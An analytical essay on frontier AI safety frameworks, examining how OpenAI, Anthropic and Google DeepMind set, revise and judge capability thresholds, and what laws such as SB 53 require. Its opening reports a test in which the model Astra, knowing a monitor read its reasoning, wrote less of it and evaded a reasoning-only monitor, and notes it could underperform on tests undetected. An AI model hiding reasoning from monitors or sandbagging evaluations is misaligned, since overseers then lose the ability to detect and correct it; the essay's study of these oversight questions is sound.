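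OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. In one test, the company instructed Astra to attack a decoy. When Astra also had information that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less of it, though nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor with access only to the reasoning then caught fewer of the attacks, but one that also had access to Astra's actions caught all of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the company's reduced ability to monitor Astra among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

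If a High or Critical model has some ability to undermine safeguards, one response in OpenAI's framework is to make its case for the safeguards "robust to the discovered capability". OpenAI argued that Astra was better aligned than Sol and less likely to break restrictions, and that monitors with full information still worked in this test. These arguments may well be enough, but Astra could still underperform on tests when instructed to without being detected, and the public summary of OpenAI's safeguards report gives no figure for how much risk the company's leadership accepted.

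### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI's duty to halt was supposed to last until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI has a written standard for High security, with requirements under six headings that range from access management to outside audits. A comparable document for Critical would list what any Critical model needs, so that outsiders could check the next such model against it.

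OpenAI does not appear to have published such a standard by early December 2026, or the rewritten framework it promised in August. The latest public version is still the one OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, but it describes the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" for that document, not as something the document replaces.

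OpenAI has published several partial substitutes. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called these guidelines initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one of these stages to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

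The November document is in some ways better than the old framework, which contained little about training. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. At that time, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools. But the November document organises safeguards by stage rather than by capability level, so it describes what OpenAI does with its frontier models in general without specifying which measures a Critical model needs and a High one doesn't.

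OpenAI could reply that the clause requires it to specify a standard, not to publish one, and that it keeps a fuller safeguards report that would help attackers if released. The concern about sensitive details is reasonable, but OpenAI published its High standard without giving attackers much help, and it could write a Critical standard at the same level of generality.

Because OpenAI failed to update its framework in time, it judged Astra by criteria it had written sixteen months earlier, before it knew how the model would perform. If it had finished the rewrite in August, it would have been redefining Critical when it already had a model that might be Critical, and the determination would have been weaker evidence. However, OpenAI worked out the required response to a Critical model only while it was preparing to release one.

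The same problem could soon arise in biology, where the framework also calls for a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified a standard. In September, the company reported that it was beginning to prepare for that threshold. It was developing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model. It had also brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to discuss the main obstacles such an expert would face and which safeguards might help.

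## Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A developer that rewrites a threshold can nearly always give a sensible reason, even when it mainly wants to escape a burdensome requirement, so outsiders need some way to tell whether the revision is justified.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can doubt a developer's verdicts without accusing anyone of lying. The argument goes like this:

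1. One company writes the threshold, tests the model, judges the result and can amend the rule.
2. The company loses time or money if it finds that a model has crossed.
3. It learns how much it stands to lose only as its models get close.
4. The wording leaves enough room for a reasonable person to reach either verdict.
5. People who judge their own case with that much room tend to favour themselves, often without noticing.

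If all five premises hold, a verdict of "not crossed" adds little to the developer's own opinion.

Few people would dispute the first premise. METR, SecureBio and others have tested models or reviewed reports, but the developer made every determination described so far.

The second premise holds better for some thresholds than for others. ASL-3 security took up a noticeable share of Anthropic's staff, and a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to halt, but a High rating in self-improvement adds almost no burden for OpenAI if the model is already High in biology. Where the burden is real, people inside the companies notice it. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite partly by admitting that it had a reason under the old policy not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds. The employee who led the rewrite described enormous pressure to find that models lacked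 the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for the rewrite, and this account helped his case, but companies don't often volunteer that their safety judgements were under pressure.

The same employee's account supports the third premise. By early 2026, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. People inside the company understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without something like a pause. Defenders of flexible frameworks can reply that developers also gain useful knowledge just as their commitments become hard to meet.

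Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how close the evidence is to the threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored so far below most of OpenAI's cutoffs for Critical biology that no plausible reading of the results would have changed the verdict. Anthropic's research pace in July 2026 was so close to a doubling that the choice of baseline might have determined the verdict. The sceptic's conclusion is too strong for cases like OpenAI's but about right for close cases like Anthropic's. Unfortunately, close cases are also where outsiders most need a verdict they can trust.

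The best defence of revisable frameworks is that a revision shouldn't count against a developer at all. Companies knew very little when they wrote their early commitments, and rigid commitments to the wrong things do harm. Staff spend time on compliance when other work would reduce more risk, they learn to satisfy the letter of the rule, and their colleagues come to resent safety work. Under ASL-3, for example, Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The employee who led the rewrite of the company's framework thought this was a reasonable bet but worried that it had crowded out duller, broader security improvements. On his view, people should judge each change on its merits, with no presumption for or against it.

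This would be fine if outsiders could see the merits, but the facts they would need are usually inside the company.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that Anthropic shouldn't pause merely because it once said it would, if pausing makes no sense. But he thinks that it broke promises people had relied on, and that its future commitments should be trusted less as a result, even if dropping the old ones was right. He gives Anthropic credit for dropping them openly and in advance, which he considers much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

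### How scientists treat their own plans

The fifth premise is about how people behave. A good deal of evidence on it comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers register a plan and then report their own results.

Of 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that leading journals published in 2008, only 147 were adequately registered, meaning that they were registered before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 46 of those 147 (31 percent), the main outcome in the article differed in some way from the registered one.

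Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, went further and tried to get the record corrected. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial in five leading medical journals against the plan its researchers had written before starting. If the researchers had changed an outcome and said so, the team counted it as correctly reported. Even by this lenient standard, 58 of 67 trials needed a correction. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The team sent 58 letters to the journals, which published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. The *New England Journal*'s editors explained that they use their own judgement about which outcomes to report, which is similar to the "holistic judgment" that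 OpenAI reserves for itself.

Such results are common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29 and 37 percent of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27 percent) in gastroenterology and liver disease. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but the problem persists after two decades of registration.

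Psychologists have done no better. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first articles to earn a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*. It excluded 11 of 38 plans because the final version was unclear or basic details were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. In a much smaller sample, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that four papers, or 28 percent, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

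Many of these deviations were harmless. In one study that Claesen and colleagues describe, the researchers planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. A count of deviations therefore shows that people depart from their plans, but not that they do so in their own favour, as the sceptic assumes.

The direction of the changes is better evidence for that. The effect of the change could be worked out in only 23 of the 46 altered trials from 2008, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared trials that had changed a main outcome since registration with trials that hadn't. Treatments appeared about 16 percent more effective in the first group, measured by odds ratios. The result is somewhat fragile, since the gap fell to 4 percent, well within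 the range of chance, without the trials that had more than two treatment groups.

The fifth premise is therefore reasonably accurate on average. Researchers with a publication at stake seem to favour themselves when they depart from a plan, although the effect is often modest or impossible to measure. A developer with its main product at stake has a stronger motive, but probably also has more people inside the organisation who would object.

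### Where the comparison with science fails

Careless testing is a bigger problem for frameworks than for most scientific research. Scientists usually want to find an effect, and careless measurement tends to hide effects, so a sloppy researcher often gets an unwelcome null result. For a developer, however, the most convenient finding is that the dangerous capability is absent, and careless testing tends to produce that finding.

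A drug stays the same throughout a trial, and so does the meaning of a blood pressure reading. Thresholds and tests for AI models go out of date much faster, so justified revisions should be much more common than in medicine. The medical figures therefore can't serve as a benchmark for how many changes are too many.

There are also too few frameworks to test statistically for bias. Researchers could estimate the bias in clinical trials only because they had hundreds of trials to compare. Three developers have together made perhaps two dozen notable changes to their frameworks, no two alike, so outsiders have to judge each change individually.

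### Six signs to look for

Outsiders can't observe a developer's motives, but they can often find out six things about a revision:

- Timing: had the developer already seen how the affected model performed?
- Direction: does the change make the developer's obligations lighter or heavier?
- Disclosure: did the developer announce the change plainly and keep the old text available?
- Stated reason: is the reason specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong?
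- The old result: did the developer also report what the old rule would have given?
- Approval: did anyone outside the company have to agree?

#### Timing

Critics usually notice a revision's timing first, but a revision shortly before a launch is weaker evidence of a convenient change than it looks. If a developer ships a model every eight weeks, a revision on a random date has a 25 percent chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch. With six revisions on random dates, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82 percent, so a critic will usually find one that looks suspicious. The chance that three or more do is still 17 percent.

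Coincidences mean more when launches are further apart. Anthropic released three leading models between October 2024 and May 2025, roughly 15 weeks apart on average, which lowers the chance to about 13 percent. It revised its policy three times around then, and two of the revisions came within about a week of the next launch. Random dates would produce at least two such coincidences out of three about 5 percent of the time. (I should not be taken as a test result, this figure, since anyone can pick a striking stretch of dates after looking at the calendar.)

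Honest developers also have a reason to revise their policies shortly before a launch, because they have to read them closely then and discover ambiguities. Suppose honest developers make 60 percent of their revisions in that period, and self-serving ones make 80 percent of theirs. Someone who thought a given revision was equally likely to be honest or self-serving should raise their probability that it was self-serving only from 50 to 57 percent on learning that it came just before a launch.

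Knowing whether the developer had seen the results when it made the revision would be more useful. Clinical trial registries keep dated histories, which let Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) get closer to this in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*. Of the 1,746 trials they examined at German university hospitals, 159 (9 percent) had a change to the registered main outcome after the trial ended and before the results came out. Developers publish launch dates but seldom the date on which someone first saw a model's scores, so outsiders have to rely on the launch date.

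#### Direction and disclosure

A change that reduces the developer's obligations deserves more scrutiny, for the reasons the trial evidence suggests. But a change that adds obligations doesn't always deserve less, because an obligation far in the future can demand little of the developer now. For example, Anthropic added its threshold for state weapons programmes when it had barely begun to define the safeguards the threshold would require.

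Disclosure matters because a later reader may not know that anything changed. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 292 trials against the published articles. In 161 of them, the main outcome had changed at some point, and only two of the 161 articles mentioned it. In 41 trials, the researchers had altered the registry entry and then published results that matched the new version, so comparing the article with the latest entry would not have revealed the change.

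A safety report will likewise match the current framework, whatever the framework used to require. This makes Anthropic's public archive of old versions more valuable than it might seem. Its list offers a marked-up comparison for four of the seven revisions up to May 2026, though not for the February rewrite, where the changes were largest. (Such a comparison might have been close to unreadable.)

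#### Reasons and old results

Scientists often give no reason when they depart from a registered plan. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) examined 466 journal articles and found 124 whose main outcomes did not match the registered ones at all. Only four articles gave a specific reason for a mismatch, such as delays caused by COVID-19. AI developers nearly always give some reason, but the quality varies. An auditor could check OpenAI's claim that some of its research problems were unsolvable under test conditions. It is harder to see how anyone could check whether a new definition will "better track the threat model of concern".

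I think reporting the old result is the most informative of the six, because it shows readers whether the change made any difference. One of the psychology studies in Claesen and colleagues' sample does this well. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed a particular check, and eight people did. They also excluded four others who had plainly ignored the instructions, and told readers that this was not in the plan. They reported that including those four would not have changed any of the results, so readers don't have to decide whether to trust their reason for the exclusion.

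#### Approval

Psychology also has some evidence on outside approval. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. It found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the registered reports.

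Some of that large difference may come from researchers choosing this format for riskier ideas. Other comparisons show smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) cites two that mixed registered reports with studies whose plans no reviewer had approved. The share of positive results was 64 percent in the mixed group and 79 percent in the comparison group in one, and 48 and 66 percent in the other. This fits the idea that approval in advance has a larger effect than registration alone, but the studies drew on different literatures and can't settle the question. Parapsychologists used a version of registered reports long before mainstream psychologists did, and Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that those reports also contained fewer significant results than traditional articles.

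Developers could adopt only part of this arrangement. An outside body could approve a threshold, a test and a cutoff before anyone tests the model. But a journal also removes the researcher's incentive to favor one result by promising to publish either way, and nobody can promise a developer that it will do equally well whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous.

Approval also achieves little if the approver doesn't check what changed. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), which covers sports science, found that more than two thirds of preregistered articles reported hypotheses that were not in the plan. It also cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, where only 18 percent of the reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration and 10 percent discussed how it related to the final manuscript.

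### Six revisions compared

| Change | Timing | Direction | Disclosure | Stated reason | Result under the old rule | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes, March 2025 | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 | Heavier | Announced | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | Unaffected, as the novice threshold stayed | Company |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | A day before o3 | Lighter | Announced | New criteria, open to dispute | Not reported for o3 | Company |
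| Anthropic exempts more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Lighter | Marked up, but called minor | Specific, only partly convincing | Not reported | Company |
| Anthropic drops its entry-level researcher threshold, February 2026 | Two weeks after clearing Claude Opus 4.6 | Lighter | Announced as part of a full rewrite | General | Reported for Opus 4.6 | Company |
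| Anthropic adds a second baseline for research speed, July 2026 | A week before the date its risk report covers | Lighter | In the changelog | Specific | Not published | Company |
| OpenAI replaces two Critical biology tests, September 2026 | Work began before Astra's tests | Unclear | In the system card | Specific faults in the old tests | Reported, with the same verdict | Company, after surveying experts on cutoffs |

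The replacement of the biology tests is the best-justified revision, mainly because OpenAI still ran the old tests. Its one weakness is that the date of the new cutoffs is uncertain.

The insider exemption does worst on timing, direction and the old result, though that doesn't prove it was wrong. One sentence from an auditor confirming that the company had met the old standard on 13 May would have removed most of the suspicion.

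Anthropic removed the threshold in February 2026, two weeks after publishing its finding on Opus 4.6, so it can't have removed it to avoid applying it to that model. But Anthropic had just admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and the removal may have spared it a harder decision about the next model. Reporting a result under the old rule removes suspicion about the current model, but not about later ones unless the developer keeps applying the old rule for a while.

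The July baseline mattered little in the end because Anthropic met the narrower threshold by November, but nobody could have known that in July.

The approval column hardly varies, because each company can amend its own policy, so it doesn't help rank these six changes. It does show that all six lacked outside approval, the safeguard that seems to have made the most difference in psychology.

These signs would also become less useful if developers started writing with them in mind, because an insincere company would publish a marked-up text and a specific reason too. A company would find it much harder to fake the result of applying the old rule, or the agreement of someone with the power to refuse.

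### When developers trigger their own thresholds

The sceptical argument is weaker because developers don't always find that their models are safe. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in biology. OpenAI later determined that Astra was Critical and that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

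Developers have sometimes ruled against themselves, which refutes the strict sceptical argument that they never do. The evidence still fits a weaker version, that developers admit a crossing when they can manage the consequences. Anthropic had started work on ASL-3 before needing it. OpenAI had its safeguards nearly ready when it determined that Astra was Critical, and its finding on self-improvement required almost nothing new. By the time Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, it had removed the duty to pause. The most burdensome decisions were probably Anthropic's in May 2025 and OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026, though OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

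An honest developer that prepared well would have produced the same record. A clearer test of whether a developer is honest or just reaches convenient verdicts would be a model that crossed a threshold when the required safeguards were nowhere near ready, so that an honest verdict would mean months of delay. No developer has publicly reported such a case. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would eventually force it to pause. According to Mowshowitz, a critic set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0 percent.

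A company may also benefit from announcing that its model is dangerous, and a finding is evidence of candour only to the extent that announcing it does the company more harm than good. The benefit depends on the capability. A model that can break into hardened systems appeals to governments and to companies that want to find their own weaknesses first. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research appeals to investors, and Anthropic announced its November finding in a prospectus, although it may have had little choice, since a company selling shares also has legal reasons not to hide a risk. But hardly anyone will pay more for a model because it might help a novice make a pathogen, and the filters that came with the pathogen finding annoyed legitimate biologists. The weapons cases are therefore better evidence of candour than the hacking or research cases.

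Admitting several threshold crossings also makes a developer more believable when it denies the next one. If the admissions placed little burden on the developer and the denial benefits it greatly, outsiders should give the admissions little weight when judging the denial.

There are also too few cases to be reassuring, because even a perfect record would be compatible with quite a high rate of failure. Suppose there had been exactly six real crossings so far and developers had declared every one. Developers who would miss or explain away 39 percent of crossings would still have about a 5 percent chance of declaring all six, since 0.61⁶ is roughly 0.05.

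Nobody knows whether the record is perfect, because outsiders can't distinguish a crossing that a developer missed or explained away from no crossing at all. Medical researchers have the registered plan, the published article and sometimes the underlying data, but they could work out the effect of a switched outcome in only half of the altered trials from 2008. For a frontier model, outsiders would need someone to retest it with the same access and under the wording that the developer has since replaced.

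## Who judges the result and who may change the rule

Running a safety framework involves four powers: setting the criterion (the threshold, with its tests and cutoffs), running the test, declaring the result, and amending the framework's text. A developer can keep all four or give some to others. Giving up only one may achieve little. If an outside laboratory tests a model but the developer picks the cutoff after seeing the score, the developer can still choose a cutoff that produces the result it wants.

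At the end of 2026, the three companies still hold nearly all of these powers themselves.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criterion | The board, on a proposal from management | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The company, which names no one |
| Running the test | Staff, with some outside testers | Staff, with outside testers when OpenAI thinks a model needs them | Staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
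| Declaring the result | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | The company, which names no one |
| Amending the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, whom the board can overrule | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

### Inside the companies

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In a close case, a new reading of a threshold can matter as much as an amendment, and it doesn't need the board's approval.

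Until October 2024, Anthropic's board was supposed to approve the company's evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this arrangement because its most accurate tests changed too often. That is a fair objection, since a board that meets every few months can't keep up with tests that change every few weeks. But after the change, no one outside the testing team had to agree to a test beforehand.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, but leadership makes the final decision on both the results and changes to the rules. Outside testers take part only if OpenAI invites them. It promises to do so if it judges that a model needs deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

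Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to describe because the company doesn't identify who judges the result or who may change the rule. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves "the appropriate governance function" to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's website lists four dated versions of the framework, so outsiders can see when the text changed but not who agreed to the changes.

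The company can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it decides that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk is acceptable. This keeps the alert useful, but the company that moves the threshold also judges whether the model is safe enough. It could reduce suspicion by applying the new threshold only to later models.

### Anthropic's external reviewers

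On 29 April 2026, according to its list of policy changes, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and began requiring the trust's approval of the reviewers the company selects. The trust can request a review without the chief executive's agreement.

A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. Its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

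Reviewers can't change the verdict and usually comment after the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days, so those comments can arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at the report, and may require this later.

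METR's review of the August 2026 risk report shows what such a reviewer can add. METR's doubts about the threshold for automated research gave outsiders a much clearer idea of how close the decision was, though Anthropic's verdict stood.

Anthropic must commission a full review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold. Unless the trust intervenes, the company can therefore avoid a compulsory review by concluding that its model does not cross the threshold, which is the conclusion outsiders would most want checked.

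Anthropic's November announcement leaves it unclear whether this rule applies yet. The company said its overall pace of research had met the threshold, but judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself had not. A strict reader of the policy could argue that no model is "highly capable" yet, so Anthropic is not yet required to have a review. I think the more natural reading is that the duty now applies, because the policy treats a dramatic acceleration as one way of meeting the threshold. Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, should show which reading the company has adopted.

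Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive each risk report without redactions, and they can report violations anonymously. Until July, Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review only checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so a company that reached the wrong conclusion could still pass.

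### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, reproduces its text. The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must do the following:

- Write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it.
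- Review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

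The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception doesn't excuse a company that fails to follow its framework.

Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company covered by these duties takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours. A long delay to a leading model would probably cost far more than one fine, so the law's deterrent effect depends more on publicity, repeated violations and the prospect of a lawsuit.

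SB 53 leaves all four powers with the developer. The developer must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the law doesn't say what they should contain. The developer can amend them without anyone's permission and explain the change up to 30 days later. By then, it may have released the model that the change affected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

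In the bill, lawmakers told a state agency to recommend updates each year to the definitions of who is covered. They told it to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify, but set no such aim for the thresholds.

### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must describe risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, and may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. When they change one, they must record the date and reason and send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days.

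The code therefore lets a regulator see every amendment early, which California does not. It also asks for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

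Signatories still write most of the content. METR (2025) published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code, and left some sections as placeholders. Two companies could follow the same template and set very different cutoffs.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. This office could become a knowledgeable outside reader of the frameworks, but developers will still decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold.

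GovAI notes that all three laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. This helps explain why the laws largely did not change who holds the four powers.

### Whether the law rewards vaguer promises

A law that holds companies to their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. Suppose one developer writes that it will halt development if its model reaches a threshold, and another writes that it will take appropriate measures. If both reach it and continue training with some extra safeguards, the attorney general has a case against the first developer but almost none against the second. The second may be no more dangerous than the first, and its legal position is better only because its commitment was less specific.

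Some evidence suggests that companies have responded to this incentive. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. The document's top tier for hacking ability repeats the Critical definition from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but omits the clause about halting development. OpenAI promises instead not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The new document also omits the fivefold speed-up test for AI research, and describes a top-tier model as "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects.

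The difference would have mattered in August, when OpenAI only partly paused its work on Astra. Critics can argue that this breached the promise to halt, but the document written for regulators contains no such promise.

Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. About two months later, it removed the general duty to pause from the voluntary policy. Anthropic had written that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices, and it was open about dropping the pause. But even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, SB 53 would have required it only to publish the change and a justification.

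There is also an innocent explanation for having two documents. Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is far higher, so a single document would have to switch between the two definitions. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Neither company gave legal exposure as its reason for separating the documents.

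The legal documents are broader in some ways, too. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, which the European code requires companies to consider. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion a year earlier. But it sets no capability tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. So the law seems to have led OpenAI to cover more risks while promising less about what it will do. The size of this effect can't be measured, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have written without the law.

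SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary documents, because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The attorney general could probably act against a developer that falsely announced it had halted work under its voluntary policy. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks together describe its practices, so a court might consider both.

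### The White House accord's auditors

Anthropic thinks that third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. In a separate policy proposal, it lists testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators among the functions Congress might take on. The federal government has come closest to this with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

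Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

It isn't yet clear whether the auditors will examine capability thresholds. Internal controls are normally procedures for making sure a company's staff follow its rules. An auditor who checked them could find out, for example, whether the Safety Advisory Group saw every test result before giving its advice. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were hard enough or the cutoff was sensible. Anthropic already commissions a review of its procedures, so an audit limited to controls would change less there than at a company without such a review.

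The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. They may choose accountants and later find that they needed people who can test a model for hacking ability.

### Rewriting a clause so that an outsider can resolve it

OpenAI's first criterion for Critical hacking ability concerns zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The version below settles the points on the earlier checklist for a resolvable threshold, using numbers that are only illustrative.

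- **Version.** This is version 1, effective 1 March 2027. An outside archive holds a dated copy.
- **Test.** The judge draws ten systems at random from a published list of fully updated browsers, operating systems, phones and cloud platforms. The model gets 72 hours on each, with up to 64 helper agents and no human help. The developer supplies a version that almost never refuses.
- **Cutoff.** The model is Critical if it takes full control of at least three of the ten using flaws that were not public when the test began.
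- **Judge.** An outside organisation, which the clause names, runs the test and publishes the result within 14 days. The developer must hand over any model that has broken into one such system in its own tests, and must treat it as Critical until the judge reports.
- **Response.** Development halts until the developer has published a Critical standard and the judge confirms that its safeguards meet it. Safety work in an isolated environment may continue.
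- **Amendments.** A change takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes it.
- **Models in training.** A model stays under the version that was in force when its training began, unless a later version is stricter.

Two outsiders could now watch the test and agree on the result. OpenAI would have had to send Astra to the judge, because Astra broke into an operating system and a browser in OpenAI's own trials. Those trials don't show whether it would have broken into three systems drawn at random, but the test would have shown that.

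#### What each addition costs

The dated copy costs almost nothing. It mostly takes away the developer's freedom to be vague about what it used to promise.

The test requires many more resources. Running ten systems one after another takes 30 days. Running them together takes three days, but requires up to 640 helper agents and enough experts to supervise them. The judge must also report any new flaws to the software's makers. The developer will know what kind of systems are on the list, so it could train the model to do badly on them without making it much safer elsewhere.

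A sharp cutoff also misclassifies some models near it. If each attempt were independent, a model that could break into half of all such systems would still break into fewer than three out of ten about 5 percent of the time. A model that could break into only a fifth of them would count as Critical about 32 percent of the time. Testing more systems would reduce both errors but cost more. The clause also omits OpenAI's other criterion, about new kinds of attack on a defended target, because a laboratory test can't easily reproduce a company whose security staff respond to the attack.

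Giving an outside judge access to a model that may be extremely dangerous creates another place from which someone could steal it. Few organisations are qualified, and most would depend on developers for money or access. A judge may be too lenient because it wants more work, or too strict because it fears blame for a disaster. The 14 days needn't cause much delay by themselves, since OpenAI took 25 days to get from its warning about Astra to its own determination. But the clause still relies on the developer to report its first successful break-in honestly, so the judge doesn't remove the need for whistleblowers.

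Ninety days' notice stops a developer from rewriting the threshold just before a launch. At present, Anthropic only has to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect. If OpenAI had published its promised rewrite on 18 August under this clause, the new text would have applied from 16 November, more than ten weeks after Astra's release. However, a faulty test would also stay in force for those ninety days. Halting work for three months over a flaw like the one in OpenAI's old protein-binding test would be excessive. The judge could be allowed to suspend a faulty test at once, provided that it published the fault and the result under the old rule.

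#### The danger of locking in a bad threshold

Keeping models already in training under the old rule is probably both the most valuable addition and the most dangerous. It works a little like a registered report. Without it, a developer could announce an amendment early, wait 90 days and then apply the weaker rule to a model whose scores it had already seen.

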